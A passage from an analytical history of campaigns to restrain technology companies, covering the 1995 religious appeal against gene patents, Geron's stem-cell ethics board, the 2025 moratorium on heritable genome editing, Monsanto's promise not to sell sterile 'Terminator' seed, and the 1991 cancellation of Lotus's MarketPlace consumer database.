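By the 1990s the industry depended on patents, which religious leaders challenged next. On May 18, 1995, they held a press conference in Washington to announce the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting. Friend, a Roman Catholic bishop who signed the appeal, writes in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents* that it had about 185 signers, including 91 Roman Catholic bishops. Newspapers gave figures from 180 to about 200. Protestant, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders also signed the statement, which called humans and animals creations of God that nobody should patent as human inventions.

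The idea for the appeal came from Jeremy Rifkin, a longtime critic of biotechnology, and a United Methodist task force on genetics, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (1995). Naik's *Biotechnology Through the Eyes of an Opponent* (2000) describes how Rifkin had already fought recombinant DNA research before the NIH committee and in the courts. The appeal was narrower than those campaigns because it objected to owning genes but left room for using them in medicine. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) noted that the appeal had won over many religious leaders who had never spoken on the subject, and suggested that ambiguous wording might have helped. An appeal worded that way can attract many signers who would disagree about what to do next.

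The industry responded quickly. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented 560 companies, planned to rally patient groups, and the head of a Parkinson's disease organisation warned of an "ill-thought out scare campaign". Both sides were now making moral claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Faiths Unite to Oppose Patents on Life Forms* reported the appeal alongside the companies' long-standing argument that nobody would finance risky research without patents. Even a commentator who told the Roanoke Times they were very sympathetic to the signers' moral case asked about the illness that new treatments might have prevented.

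The industry group's president, Carl Feldbaum, also told BioWorld that it was unclear whether any church formally backed the effort or whether the signers were acting on their own views. The question mattered because companies had little to fear from the 91 bishops unless the bishops could mobilize their churches' members, money or votes. Religious opinion was also divided. *Patenting Life*, published in First Things, a journal of religion and public life, defended patents and called the whole matter a "non-issue".

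Berg, who had led the pause in 1974, took the industry's side this time. He told BioWorld that the question of patenting a gene was "moot" because almost any laboratory could synthesise a stretch of DNA, and warned that efforts to block the use of human genes in treatments would have serious consequences for the industry. Companies that wanted support from a respected figure could now cite one of the scientists best known for caution.

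The signers asked the patent office to declare a moratorium until Congress could ban such patents, but no member of Congress had introduced a bill to do so. Rifkin was planning a legislative or legal challenge, but BioWorld reported that the religious groups were not. In June the Southern Baptist Convention also called for a moratorium and talked about pressing prominent Southern Baptist politicians. In July, BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995) described the campaign as "a small flare-up" that politicians hardly seemed to have noticed. The industry's strategy by then was to say little and wait for the campaign to fade.

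No company is known to have given up a gene patent because of the appeal. In Luders's terms, a biotechnology company faced a high cost if it gave in, perhaps losing its ability to raise money at all, and almost no cost if it refused. Many biotechnology companies had nothing on sale in 1995 for churchgoers to boycott, whereas GE's critics could ask hospitals to buy another firm's scanner. Refusing a medicine is also much harder than switching brands of light bulb.

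A smaller protest in the same period was more successful. More than thirty organisations representing indigenous peoples objected to NIH's attempts to patent viral DNA from people in Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands, and NIH eventually dropped one of the applications. NIH was a public agency with no investors to satisfy, and the objectors spoke for the communities the samples came from.

American patents on naturally occurring human genes ended in 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics in a case brought by scientific societies, researchers and patients. The Court held that isolating DNA does not make it an invention, which somewhat resembles the religious leaders' argument without its appeal to God. But the Court based its ruling on older patent law about products of nature, and gene patenting had continued for eighteen years after the religious leaders' appeal,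 so it is hard to give the appeal much of the credit.

### Geron's ethics advisory board

The biotechnology company Geron asked religious thinkers for advice, as some AI companies have done more recently. It financed the university scientists who first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Isolating them destroys an embryo a few days old. Federal law barred government money for such research, so it was privately funded and had less public oversight.

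Geron was already financing the research when it set up its ethics advisory board in 1998, and the scientists published their results that November. The board was therefore too late to influence Geron's decision to pay for isolating the cells, though it could still influence what the company did with them.

The board's report, *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999), appeared in March 1999 in the Hastings Center Report, a leading bioethics journal. The five authors all agreed that scientists could conduct the research ethically if they met certain conditions, including informed consent from the couples who donated embryos, no reproductive cloning, concern for global justice and approval by an independent ethics board. According to a paper in *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*, they put the moral status of the embryo, the basis of the central objection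 to the research, first among the questions they considered.

The charge that the board gave Geron cover rests partly on this order of events. A company about to face a fierce public argument could point to theologians who had examined its work and found it acceptable. The board's unanimity is also weak evidence of religious opinion in general, because Geron chose the members. Many Catholics and evangelicals believe that destroying an embryo is gravely wrong whatever the benefits, and a board that included someone with that view would hardly have been unanimous. The agreement did usefully show that some serious theologians could accept the research.

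The members have a reasonable defence. They published their reasoning where other ethicists could attack it, and two of them, Karen Lebacqz and Ted Peters, gave evidence to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission in January 1999. Advisers who only wanted to protect a client could have written a private memo. Early advice also isn't always possible, because a company may not know it has an ethical problem until the experiments start to work. And the board's conditions might have constrained later research, even though they came too late for the first cells, whose donors had consented, properly or not, before the board existed.

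There is no well-known example of Geron changing a consent form, refusing a partner or dropping an experiment because the board objected. Such an example would settle whether the board influenced the company. Without one, the board seems to have contributed sincere public argument about stem cells but had little effect on Geron's decisions.

### The 2025 call for a moratorium on heritable editing

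Scientists are again asking for a pause, this time on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that later generations can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

In May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance is an advocacy group whose more than 400 members include biotechnology companies. The statement followed a March 26 meeting in Washington at which religious leaders joined scientists, executives and patients. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* reported that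 the statement appeared in the journal *Cytotherapy* on May 21. The three organizations announced it on May 27.

The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that the technique is unsafe, that almost nobody needs it and that society has not agreed to it. It also lists ways to enforce a pause, such as strengthening legal bans, withholding money and academic rewards from researchers who defy the pause, and restricting their access to equipment and materials. Berg's committee had relied much more on the goodwill of colleagues.

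The safety case against embryo editing is strong. An editing tool may change only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely remove only a few for testing, so it can't be sure before a pregnancy that the edit worked in all of them. The medical case for editing is also weak for now, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass the disease to every embryo. Some enthusiasts agree that the medical case is weak. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference that germline modification was "only for enhancement".

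The three bodies have more self-interest in their position than Berg's committee had. The biologists of 1974 were postponing their own experiments, whereas the companies in the Alliance mostly sell or develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients. These companies give up little by opposing embryo editing, and a scandal over damaged babies could hurt their business. The three bodies acknowledge this risk, warning that haste would harm the credibility of the whole field. Their self-interest doesn't make them wrong, but it gives a start-up founder an easy reason to discount them.

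About ten weeks after the announcement, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie introduced a company called Manhattan Project. According to NPR (2025), it was the first company to say publicly that it planned to try to create gene-edited babies. Tie promised to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, said it was lobbying to change the federal restrictions on embryo editing. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, invested in another start-up, Preventive. A third, Bootstrap Bio, made intelligence part of its pitch.

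In November 2025 the three bodies repeated their call. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) urged regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to deny legitimacy to anyone pursuing the technique outside established ethical and legal frameworks. Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt, the Alliance's chief executive, made the case again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

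Denying legitimacy has proved difficult. Manhattan Genomics' closure in March 2026 is weak evidence that the moratorium worked, because Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" and launched a successor, Origin Genomics, the same month. In April the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, was due to host Tie in a public debate on embryo editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* asked whether the institute was helping to normalise the practice. At the end of September, as Rebecca Roberts (2026) reported in The Scientist, the journal Trends in Genetics published an opinion piece by Tie. Publication is the kind of recognition the three bodies had hoped to prevent, although the editors may reasonably have thought that printing an argument is different from endorsing it.

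The start-ups have adopted some of their critics' language. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States, on severe inherited diseases, under independent ethical review. Preventive says it wants to find out whether the technique can be safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, and one of the newspaper's reporters told KQED, a public radio station, that Preventive's executives had privately talked about finding an interested couple. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until enough laboratory research had shown the technology to be safe. These are mostly verbal commitments. Waiting for safety evidence would be a concrete decision if Preventive still waited once it had both a willing couple and a country that allowed the work.

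American law is a much firmer obstacle than the moratorium. Every year for about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any clinical study with edited embryos. The rider predates the three bodies' call and would restrain these companies even if the call had never been made. Tie has pointed to the "Right to Try" laws that several states have passed as a possible way around the federal prohibitions. Technical problems are also holding the companies back. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported in September that Origin was still testing its method in cells.

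In 1974 the people who could do the experiments mostly cared what Berg and his colleagues thought of them. A start-up backed by a cryptocurrency billionaire can do without a professional society's good opinion but still needs skilled people and good tools. Preventive's advisers include Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, and a co-inventor of prime editing, one of the more precise editing methods. The Broad Institute, which licenses that method, says its written licences forbid any use for human germline modification. If specialists refused to help and suppliers enforced terms like these, the moratorium would make the start-ups' work harder. For now, the moratorium's supporters rely largely on a budget rider that Congress has to renew every year.

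## Monsanto's promise not to sell sterile seeds

In a 1999 speech, Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked the seed and chemical company Monsanto to give up sterile seeds. The product didn't exist yet, whereas the religious leaders who opposed gene patents in 1995 wanted biotechnology companies to give up something their investors depended on. Monsanto agreed a little over three months later in a public letter to Conway. By then campaigners had been attacking the product for more than a year and the company had already begun to retreat, so Conway's speech probably mattered less than you would think from the letter.

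### Why farmers objected

The product was seed for a crop that would grow and yield normally. Farmers could eat or sell the harvest but not replant it, because its seeds would not sprout. In the original design, the company would soak its seed in the antibiotic tetracycline before selling it. This would switch on an enzyme that cut out a stretch of DNA that blocked a toxin gene. The gene would stay inactive while the plant grew, then become active as the new seeds ripened and kill their embryos.

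Seed companies liked sterile seed because a farmer who replants part of each harvest may buy a new variety only once. In rich countries, the companies already had farmers sign contracts that forbade replanting patented seed. Halweil explains in *Monsanto drops the terminator* that sterile seed would enforce the same ban biologically. It would also work where companies could not police millions of small farms.

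Sterile seeds could do the most harm in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where 80 percent of farmers depended on saving seed, according to an estimate Halweil cites. Many were too poor to buy seed every year. By saving it from the plants that did best, they also maintained varieties suited to local conditions. Some years later, a British spokesman for Monsanto defended the company by saying that farmers who didn't want genetically modified (GM) seed need not plant it. That is a reasonable answer as long as farmers can still get other seed, but critics feared that they would have fewer choices as a few large companies bought up the seed trade.

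The US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company in Mississippi, obtained the American patent on the technology in March 1998. Two months later Monsanto offered to buy Delta and Pine Land for $1.8 billion, a deal that would give it a share in a technology it had not invented. Monsanto was a much better target for a campaign than Delta and Pine Land, which few people outside farming had heard of.

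### Monsanto's retreat before the speech

The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), a Canadian campaign group with five employees, drew attention to the patent and called the technology "Terminator". In October 1998 RAFI started a letter-writing campaign against the technology. According to its *Monsanto's 'Spectre' Dims* (1998), more than 2,600 letters from 58 countries had reached the US secretary of agriculture by mid-November. A year later RAFI said that over 10,000 people in 71 countries had taken part.

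Governments and plant breeders hurt the product's prospects more directly. India's agriculture minister announced a ban on importing any seed that carried the technology. In late October 1998, CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, decided not to use it. By RAFI's figures, CGIAR supplied the breeding stock for 70 percent of the rice and wheat grown in developing countries. RAFI said cereals in those countries were the technology's intended market, so Monsanto would have had trouble selling it there even if it had ignored every protest letter.

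*Monsanto Terminates Terminator* (1999), by ETC Group (formerly RAFI), describes a high-level Monsanto meeting in December 1998 on whether to stop seeking an exclusive licence to the Terminator patent. Philip Angell, Monsanto's director of corporate communications, confirmed that the company had met to discuss Terminator and that its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, had attended. Angell gave no details beyond saying "it's an issue we have to wrestle with".

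In April 1999 Monsanto called for an independent review of all such technologies and pledged not to sell any of them until it had responded to the completed review. Farmers Weekly's *Terminator gene pledge* (1999) quotes Angell as explaining that the reaction to Terminator "was clearly becoming the dominant discussion about biotechnology" and that the company needed "some level of public acceptance to do our business". A communications director gains little by admitting that critics forced a change of policy, so this is good evidence of why Monsanto first made concessions. The pledge also came about two months before Conway spoke to the board.

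### Conway's speech to the board

Shapiro invited Conway to address Monsanto's directors as part of an effort to consult more widely. The company had reason to expect a friendly guest, because Conway was an agricultural ecologist who believed GM crops could help feed poor countries, and the Rockefeller Foundation had put more than $100 million into public research on them. Vidal (1999) reported in the Guardian that people expected mild advice that would stay private.

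Vidal dated the meeting to 14 July, which must be wrong, since the Independent had printed part of the speech on 1 July. Shapiro (1999), in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, dated the meeting to June, and Hileman (1999), in Chemical & Engineering News, dated it to late June.

The printed version of the speech, Conway's *Podium* (1999), contains eight requests. Conway asked Monsanto to support the labelling of GM food, disavow Terminator and phase out marker genes for antibiotic resistance. He wanted seed companies to protect their varieties in developing countries under a system that let farmers keep seed, instead of patenting them. He also asked Monsanto to help pay for fellowships for scientists from those countries, donate useful technologies to them, and share the profits from rices such as basmati with the countries they came from.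 His last request was that the company treat poor people as equal partners in a dialogue and not launch "a new offensive by a PR agency".

In Vidal's more dramatic account, Conway lectures the directors for over an hour and tells them to change course or face the anger of scientists, politicians and the public. The printed extract is firm but polite, and much of it is about the good that biotechnology could do. Vidal wrote after Monsanto had given way, and had help from someone involved in the talks who considered the meeting a milestone. The account may therefore make the meeting sound more like a turning point than it felt at the time.

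The foundation released Conway's demands to the press within hours. Lambrecht (1999), of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, reported that Monsanto officials were annoyed that Conway had publicised a closed meeting. Anyone could now ask Monsanto which of the eight demands it would meet, whereas the directors could have ignored them in private. Conway also supported GM crops, so the company could hardly call him an enemy of science.

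The speech's wording may also have helped. Conway later recalled that a colleague at the foundation who was trained in the humanities had extensively rewritten it. A House of Lords committee quoted several sentences from the speech with approval, all of them written by that colleague.

### Shapiro's letter

Shapiro's reply of 4 October 1999 opens with "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies", and names Terminator as one of them. This was much stronger than the April pledge because it had no end date, applied to every crop and country, and did not depend on what any review found. However, it covered only sales. Vidal reported that Monsanto would also stop researching the technology, but Shapiro had not promised that.

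Shapiro attributed the decision to "input from you and a wide range of other experts and stakeholders", including farmers, and later mentioned the concerns that Conway had raised with the board in June. He did not name RAFI or the other campaign groups.

Shapiro then conceded that Monsanto was giving up very little by making the promise. "Though we do not yet own any sterile seed technology", he wrote, the company thought it important to respond now. It would own the technology only if it completed its purchase of Delta and Pine Land. Even then, the technology was at least five years from any possible sale and might never work well enough to sell. RAFI disputed the point about ownership in ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated* (1999), saying that Monsanto held a second patent of its own. However, the number it gave is that of an international application, not a granted patent.

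The rest of the letter described the options Monsanto was keeping open. The company held patents on ways to protect its genes without making seed sterile, and had studied one that would switch off only the added trait. A farmer could replant such seed and get an ordinary crop, without the insect resistance or other engineered trait. Monsanto was not spending money on these methods, but Shapiro wrote that "we do not rule out their future development". The April pledge still applied to them, so the company would wait for a full public discussion before deciding.

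This distinction was sensible, because the strongest objection to Terminator was that it could leave a poor family with nothing to plant. Campaigners still distrusted the distinction. RAFI called the remaining methods "Traitor" technology, and the president of Canada's National Farmers Union described the promise as "welcome news in a very small sort of way" (The Western Producer, *Halt on terminator gene gets critics re-evaluating*, 1999).

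### What else was pushing Monsanto

By October 1999 Monsanto's shares had lost 35 percent of their value in a year, while Wall Street as a whole rose 30 percent. Deutsche Bank had advised investors to sell in May and again in September. Some of the fall had little to do with Terminator. A planned merger with the drug company American Home Products had collapsed in October 1998, and Monsanto had heavy debts from buying more than $8 billion of seed and biotechnology companies. Still, studies of many campaigns find that companies already losing value and getting bad press are the most likely to concede.

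Exports were falling too. The European Union had in effect stopped approving new GM crops, and Vidal reported that American corn exports to the EU were down 96 percent in a year. This explains why Monsanto wanted to look more responsive, but not why it chose to give up sterile seed. No sterile seed was on the market, so European buyers were refusing American corn for other reasons and would go on refusing it whatever Monsanto promised. But if Terminator dominated the public discussion, as Angell had said, a product with no sales was hurting Monsanto's reputation and making it harder to sell the GM crops it already had. Giving it up would lose no revenue and might improve the discussion. Analysts quoted in *No terminator gene* (Kaiser, 1999) thought the company was wise to back away.

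AstraZeneca, a British competitor, made a similar promise without a speech from Conway. Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won't Commercialize Terminator*, which reprints a RAFI press release, cites a letter dated 24 February 1999 in which AstraZeneca said it had stopped developing its own seed sterilisation technology in 1992. RAFI was sceptical because an AstraZeneca joint venture had won a new seed sterilisation patent in 1997. Still, the letter suggests that by early 1999 a large company could see that sterile seed was not worth defending in public.

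Delta and Pine Land faced the same bans and the same campaigners, but went on planning to sell sterile seed. The Department of Agriculture also refused to abandon the patent, because it wanted the technology widely licensed. The opposition swayed Monsanto but not these two, probably because Monsanto had a large GM business that the controversy could damage.

### What Conway added

People who followed the dispute disagreed about why Monsanto changed course. *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* (Graham, 2001) lists the technology's uncertain commercial prospects, Monsanto's share price and the damage to its image as factors, but concludes that "above all" the company appears to have reversed its plans in response to Conway's rebuke. RAFI's research director, Hope Shand, said that Monsanto would never have given up a profitable technology "just because it was an immoral technology", and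 that the company had finally realised the public would not accept it.

The order of events supports Shand. Monsanto had considered giving up the licence in December, and in April it had postponed any sale indefinitely. At most, Conway's speech turned that delay into a permanent promise. The promise came more than three months after the speech, and in that time the share price and export figures gave the directors further reasons to act. Vidal wrote that in July Monsanto had "no intention of backing down on Terminator", but this is hard to reconcile with the company's pledge in April.

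Conway did give Monsanto someone to concede to. As McDonnell and King argue, managers dislike making their critics more credible, and a letter to RAFI or Greenpeace would have rewarded groups that were fighting Monsanto on much more than sterile seed. By writing to Conway, Shapiro could give up Terminator while agreeing with him that biotechnology was good for the world. On this reading, Conway's speech made the promise easier to give and may have brought it forward by months or longer. This is inferred from the letter's wording, since no minutes of the board's discussions are public.

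Graham notes that the Terminator controversy was endangering the Rockefeller Foundation's own GM rice programme, so Conway and the foundation had practical reasons to want the controversy over. The directors could believe that Conway wanted GM crops to succeed, which may have made his advice easier to take than advice from someone who wanted the company to close.

Monsanto's response to Conway's other requests also suggests that cost mattered more than his standing. The biotechnology industry remained firmly opposed to mandatory labelling. By December 1999 Monsanto had hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller and was considering an advertising campaign, which is close to what Conway had warned against. Graham says that Monsanto later donated its rice genome data, in keeping with the request to share technology. But the request it granted promptly and in full, that it not sell sterile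 seeds, concerned a product it did not have.

### The promise after 1999

On 20 December, eleven weeks after the letter, Monsanto withdrew its application to merge with Delta and Pine Land and so lost its route to owning the technology. For the next seven years, Monsanto kept its promise not to sell the technology, but others owned it. Monsanto (1999) blamed the withdrawal on long delays in the antitrust review and the Justice Department's demands. ETC Group's *Monsanto Promotes Terminator Seed Technology* (2003) claims that the deal failed largely because of the Terminator controversy, but it gets the year wrong, and Guidera (1999) had reported five days before the withdrawal that government lawyers were ready to block the deal on competition grounds.

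As with GE's weapons business, one company's decision to stay out did not stop others from continuing the work. In 2001 the Department of Agriculture licensed the technology to Delta and Pine Land, which RAFI's *USDA says yes to Terminator* describes as the only company that had publicly declared it would sell sterile seed.

Governments had meanwhile taken up the question through the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, and in 2000 they adopted the decision set out in *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*. It recommends that countries approve no field tests until scientific data can justify them, and no sales until strictly controlled assessments have shown that the conditions for safe and beneficial use exist. The decision is only a recommendation, though people often call it a moratorium. The United States, where both owners of the patent were based, has never joined the convention.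 RAFI had wanted a ban and was disappointed. Governments reaffirmed and strengthened the decision in March 2006.

Monsanto's position became less clear. In 2003 one of its employees, Roger Krueger, and Harry Collins of Delta and Pine Land wrote a paper for the International Seed Federation that defended sterile seed. They argued that it could benefit small farmers and stop engineered genes from spreading to wild plants. The promise didn't cover lobbying, so the paper didn't break it, but Monsanto would have had little reason to help defend the technology if it had given it up for good.

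Monsanto later described its promise more narrowly. Its 2005 report on its pledges said that it had promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seed "in food crops", a limit that Shapiro's letter does not contain. In February 2006 the Ban Terminator Campaign, a coalition with more than 370 supporting organisations, asked whether the company now felt free to sell sterile cotton or grass. ETC Group (2006) published the correspondence. Tony Combes, a Monsanto spokesman in Britain, at first said that nothing had changed, and quoted the line in the 1999 letter about not ruling out future development, but Shapiro had written that line about the methods that leave seed fertile. Two days later Combes said that the commitment covered all of Monsanto's crops. On 27 February Diane Herndon, the company's director of public policy, apologised for the confusion and wrote, without qualification, that Monsanto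 stood by its commitment not to use genetic engineering methods that produce sterile seeds.

The campaigners could force this correction because the original promise was short, public and addressed to a named person. A vaguer statement of values would have given them nothing to compare the new wording with. They copied their letter to Conway, to the foundation's new president and to Monsanto's chief executive, and Herndon copied his reply to the same three people.

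Soon after the correction, in August 2006, Monsanto announced a second attempt to buy Delta and Pine Land. It completed the purchase on 1 June 2007 for about $1.5 billion. The conditions in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in $1.5 Billion Merger* (2007) all concern competition, and none restricts sterile seed. Monsanto now owned the sterile-seed technology that Shapiro had promised not to sell, including patents in several countries and, according to the Canadian Biotechnology Action Network (2007), the results of greenhouse tests. ETC Group's *Monsanto's Takeover of D&PL* noted that the published pledge still contained the words "in food crops", although Herndon had said the company would remove them. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds* reproduces a later version that also contains those words and adds that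 Monsanto had no plans or research that would violate the commitment.

Farmers have never planted sterile seed of this kind, so the promise has held. Monsanto deserves some credit for the years after 2007, when it owned the technology and did not use it. It gave up little, though, because contracts already stopped many of its customers from replanting, several governments would have refused to let the seed in, and any attempt to sell it would have revived the campaign.

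The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. The original American patent had expired by then, so a promise from its owner no longer stopped others from using the basic method. Shapiro's letter is also not a contract that Bayer must honour. Bayer inherited both the pledge and Delta and Pine Land's cotton business. Monsanto had narrowed the pledge to food crops, and cotton is the most obvious crop this excludes.

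## Computer professionals and the cancelled Lotus consumer database

In January 1991 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax cancelled a set of compact discs with marketing data on 120 million Americans. The discs had a price and were due to ship in March, so they were much closer to market than Monsanto's sterile seed. Computer professionals had campaigned against the product, which would very probably have gone on sale without the protest they helped start. But by 2000 other companies were selling much the same data with fewer safeguards.

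### What Lotus planned to sell

Lotus made its money from 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program. In April 1990 it announced MarketPlace: Households, which would let any business with an Apple Macintosh compile its own mailing lists. *Secrets for Sale*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives the price as $695 plus fees for lists. Users could choose people by nine criteria, so the owner of a fashionable restaurant could get the addresses of young, affluent people nearby.

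Most of the data came from Equifax, one of the three large bureaus that track how Americans repay their debts. Equifax took names and addresses from its credit files, worked out who was married from joint accounts, and used dates of birth to sort people into age bands. It estimated incomes and shopping habits mainly from where people lived, using census figures and lists bought from R.L. Polk, a firm that compiled public records. For example, someone might appear on the discs as a likely tennis player because people in their neighbourhood played tennis.

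Lotus and Equifax had thought about privacy. They left out phone numbers, actual incomes and credit data, and users could not list single women or people over 65. The companies said that nobody could look a person up by name, and they offered to remove anyone who asked. That offer would have been hard to honor because, as Kling and Allen (1993) point out in *How the Marriage of Management and Computing Intensifies the Struggle*, deleting a record from one central computer is much easier than deleting it from hundreds of thousands of discs of different ages in offices across the country.

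### The protest

One of the main opponents was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which Human Rights Watch describes as a public interest group formed to explore the impact of computers on society. It could not license or discipline anyone, so it was closer to a campaign group with expert members than to a medical or engineering society. Its Washington director, Marc Rotenberg, said the discs "simply shouldn't be allowed on the market". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also condemned them.

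They objected mainly to the use of credit files. People give information to a bank to get a loan, and the bank passes it to a credit bureau so that other lenders can judge the risk. Privacy specialists had argued since the early 1970s that nobody should use information for a second purpose without the consent of the person it describes. American law was less clear. The Fair Credit Reporting Act let bureaus share files for a "legitimate business need", and the bureaus argued that this covered marketing.

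The protest spread by email and on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, at a time when few Americans used either. Participants disagreed about what the rules should be. In November 1990, one proposed banning the storage of anyone's personal information without explicit consent for each database. Jewett (1990), in *Re: Lotus Marketplace*, replied that this might cover a personal phone book. Another participant worried about letting the government regulate what people did with computers at all. They could write to Lotus about one product without resolving these disagreements, though agreeing on a law would have required it.

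Accounts differ on what the often-repeated figure of 30,000 refers to. Garfinkel, in *New Privacy Threats* (April 1991), wrote that more than 30,000 people had asked Lotus to remove their names. Reason reported 30,000 letters of complaint, many of them sent by email. Hoffman and Metivier Carreiro, in *Computer Technology to Balance Accountability and Anonymity in Self-regulatory Privacy Regimes*, describe 30,000 electronic complaints flooding the chief executive's mailbox, and suggest calling it the first "electronic sit-in". Garfinkel's version is probably the most reliable, because it is the earliest and Lotus would have needed to keep track of removal requests. In any of these versions, the protesters were about one in 4,000 of the people in the database.

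### Why Lotus gave way

The companies attributed the cancellation to public concern, public misunderstanding and "substantial, unexpected additional costs required to fully address consumer privacy issues" in a press release on 23 January, which Forrette (1991) posted online as *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database*. Jim Manzi, Lotus's chief executive, still maintained that the product had protected privacy, but he also said that it was "not part of our core business" and that a long fight over privacy would serve Lotus badly. The critics had made the product more expensive and embarrassing than it was worth, but nothing in these statements suggests that they had changed anyone's mind at Lotus.

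The protest must have caused many of the unexpected costs, so they are not really a rival explanation. Lotus would have had to process the removal requests, keep later discs up to date and pay to reassure everyone else.

Lotus also had a much larger business to protect. Garfinkel reported that some customers were threatening to stop buying 1-2-3. Kling and Allen mention industry speculation that Lotus's managers feared losing sales of their other software, though nobody seems to have shown that sales fell. The threat was credible partly because it came from people with email, who in 1990 mostly worked at universities, technology companies and other large organisations, where many of them used spreadsheets or advised on which to buy. GE's medical division was similarly vulnerable because Catholic hospitals bought its scanners.

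In Luders's terms, Lotus would lose little by giving in and might lose a lot by holding out. Kling and Allen thought a credit bureau selling the same data from its own mainframe might have withstood the complaints, because it would not risk losing business from consumers. Most people don't choose their credit bureau, so they can't boycott it. Lexis-Nexis, whose main business is information, gave up less than Lotus when it faced a similar protest in 1996. It had offered its subscribers a database of 300 million names with addresses and birth dates. After numerous complaints, it removed Social Security numbers from the service but kept selling the rest.

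The protest deserves more credit for Lotus's decision than the campaigns against GE and Monsanto deserve for what those companies gave up. No law stopped Lotus from shipping the discs, and Garfinkel noted that other companies were already selling the same information without much public attention. The main reason for doubt is that Lotus also stopped shipping a sister product, MarketPlace: Business, which raised far fewer questions about personal privacy. That product covered seven million companies and had been on sale since October 1990. Managers may have been disappointed with the whole venture and glad of a reason to leave it. But Kling and Allen say that the Business edition was later released under a licensing arrangement, so someone thought it was worth selling.

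### What the professionals added

According to Reason, most of the consumers who wrote to complain were worried about how sensitive the data was and how well the safeguards worked. One protested that "people's salaries are their own business", mistakenly believing that the discs would list them. Lotus could call that a misunderstanding and try to correct it. It could not answer the expert objection about credit files in the same way, because that objection would still have applied if every safeguard had worked perfectly.

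Expert argument had achieved little by itself. A federal privacy commission made 155 recommendations in 1977, and Kling and Allen say that fewer than a handful became federal law. Large companies had been buying consumer data for years without provoking a reaction like the one to MarketPlace. CPSR probably helped most by explaining to a technically literate public where the data came from and why that mattered. Thousands of people then wrote to Lotus. Nobody can measure how many would have written anyway, but the explanation was more believable coming from people who worked with computers and had nothing to sell.

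Lotus and Equifax had also taken outside advice. Before developing the product, they tested the idea on focus groups and consulted someone they called "a nationally recognized consumer-privacy expert". The safeguards that followed covered what the discs would reveal and who could buy them, but not the use of credit files. The expert may never have raised that issue, or the companies may have heard the objection and thought they could proceed despite it. The consultation did little to help them once independent experts objected in public.

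### Equifax and the rest of the industry

Lotus never released the discs. Equifax went further in August 1991, announcing that it would stop renting mailing lists drawn from its credit files. It had been renting about 120 million names to some 225 direct marketers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Equifax to Stop Renting Mailing Lists to Firms*. A senior vice president told The Wall Street Journal that continuing "wouldn't be consistent with a socially responsible position". This was close to what CPSR had been arguing, which suggests, but does not prove, that the MarketPlace protest persuaded Equifax.

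But New York's attorney general had been pressing Equifax to stop, and in July New York and ten other states had sued its rival TRW, partly for selling consumers' names to marketers. The lists brought Equifax $11.5 million a year, only 1.2 percent of its sales, and a spokeswoman admitted they were "not as profitable as we thought". Equifax also kept its business of supplying lists for credit card offers. TRW said it would go on renting names despite being sued. So legal pressure alone was not enough to make a company stop, and Equifax's experience with MarketPlace may have made it quicker to give up a small business.

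An industry changes when other companies also stop, or when none of them can profitably take over the work. Equifax had an interest in this once it had given up its own lists, and in October 1991 it urged Congress to make its competitors give up theirs. CPSR wanted broader legislation that would ban credit bureaus from selling marketing data and set up a national Data Protection Board. Garfinkel says the board was part of the original proposal for the Privacy Act of 1974 and was dropped because the Ford White House strongly opposed it. Rotenberg and other specialists thought that fighting one product at a time could not work, because for every database that made the news, dozens escaped attention.

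By 2000 they were clearly right. The Los Angeles Times' *For Sale* found several companies selling household data on the internet, including Experian, the successor to TRW's credit business. Their lists covered as many as 120 million households and, unlike the Lotus discs, included phone numbers. For $11.75, Experian would sell a list of unmarried, affluent elderly women in a retirement community, almost exactly the kind of list Lotus had ruled out. Experian refused to sell fewer than 50 names at a time, but for a dollar InfoUSA let a buyer narrow the search to one person in Redondo Beach and learn their age, income bracket, home value and interest in pets.

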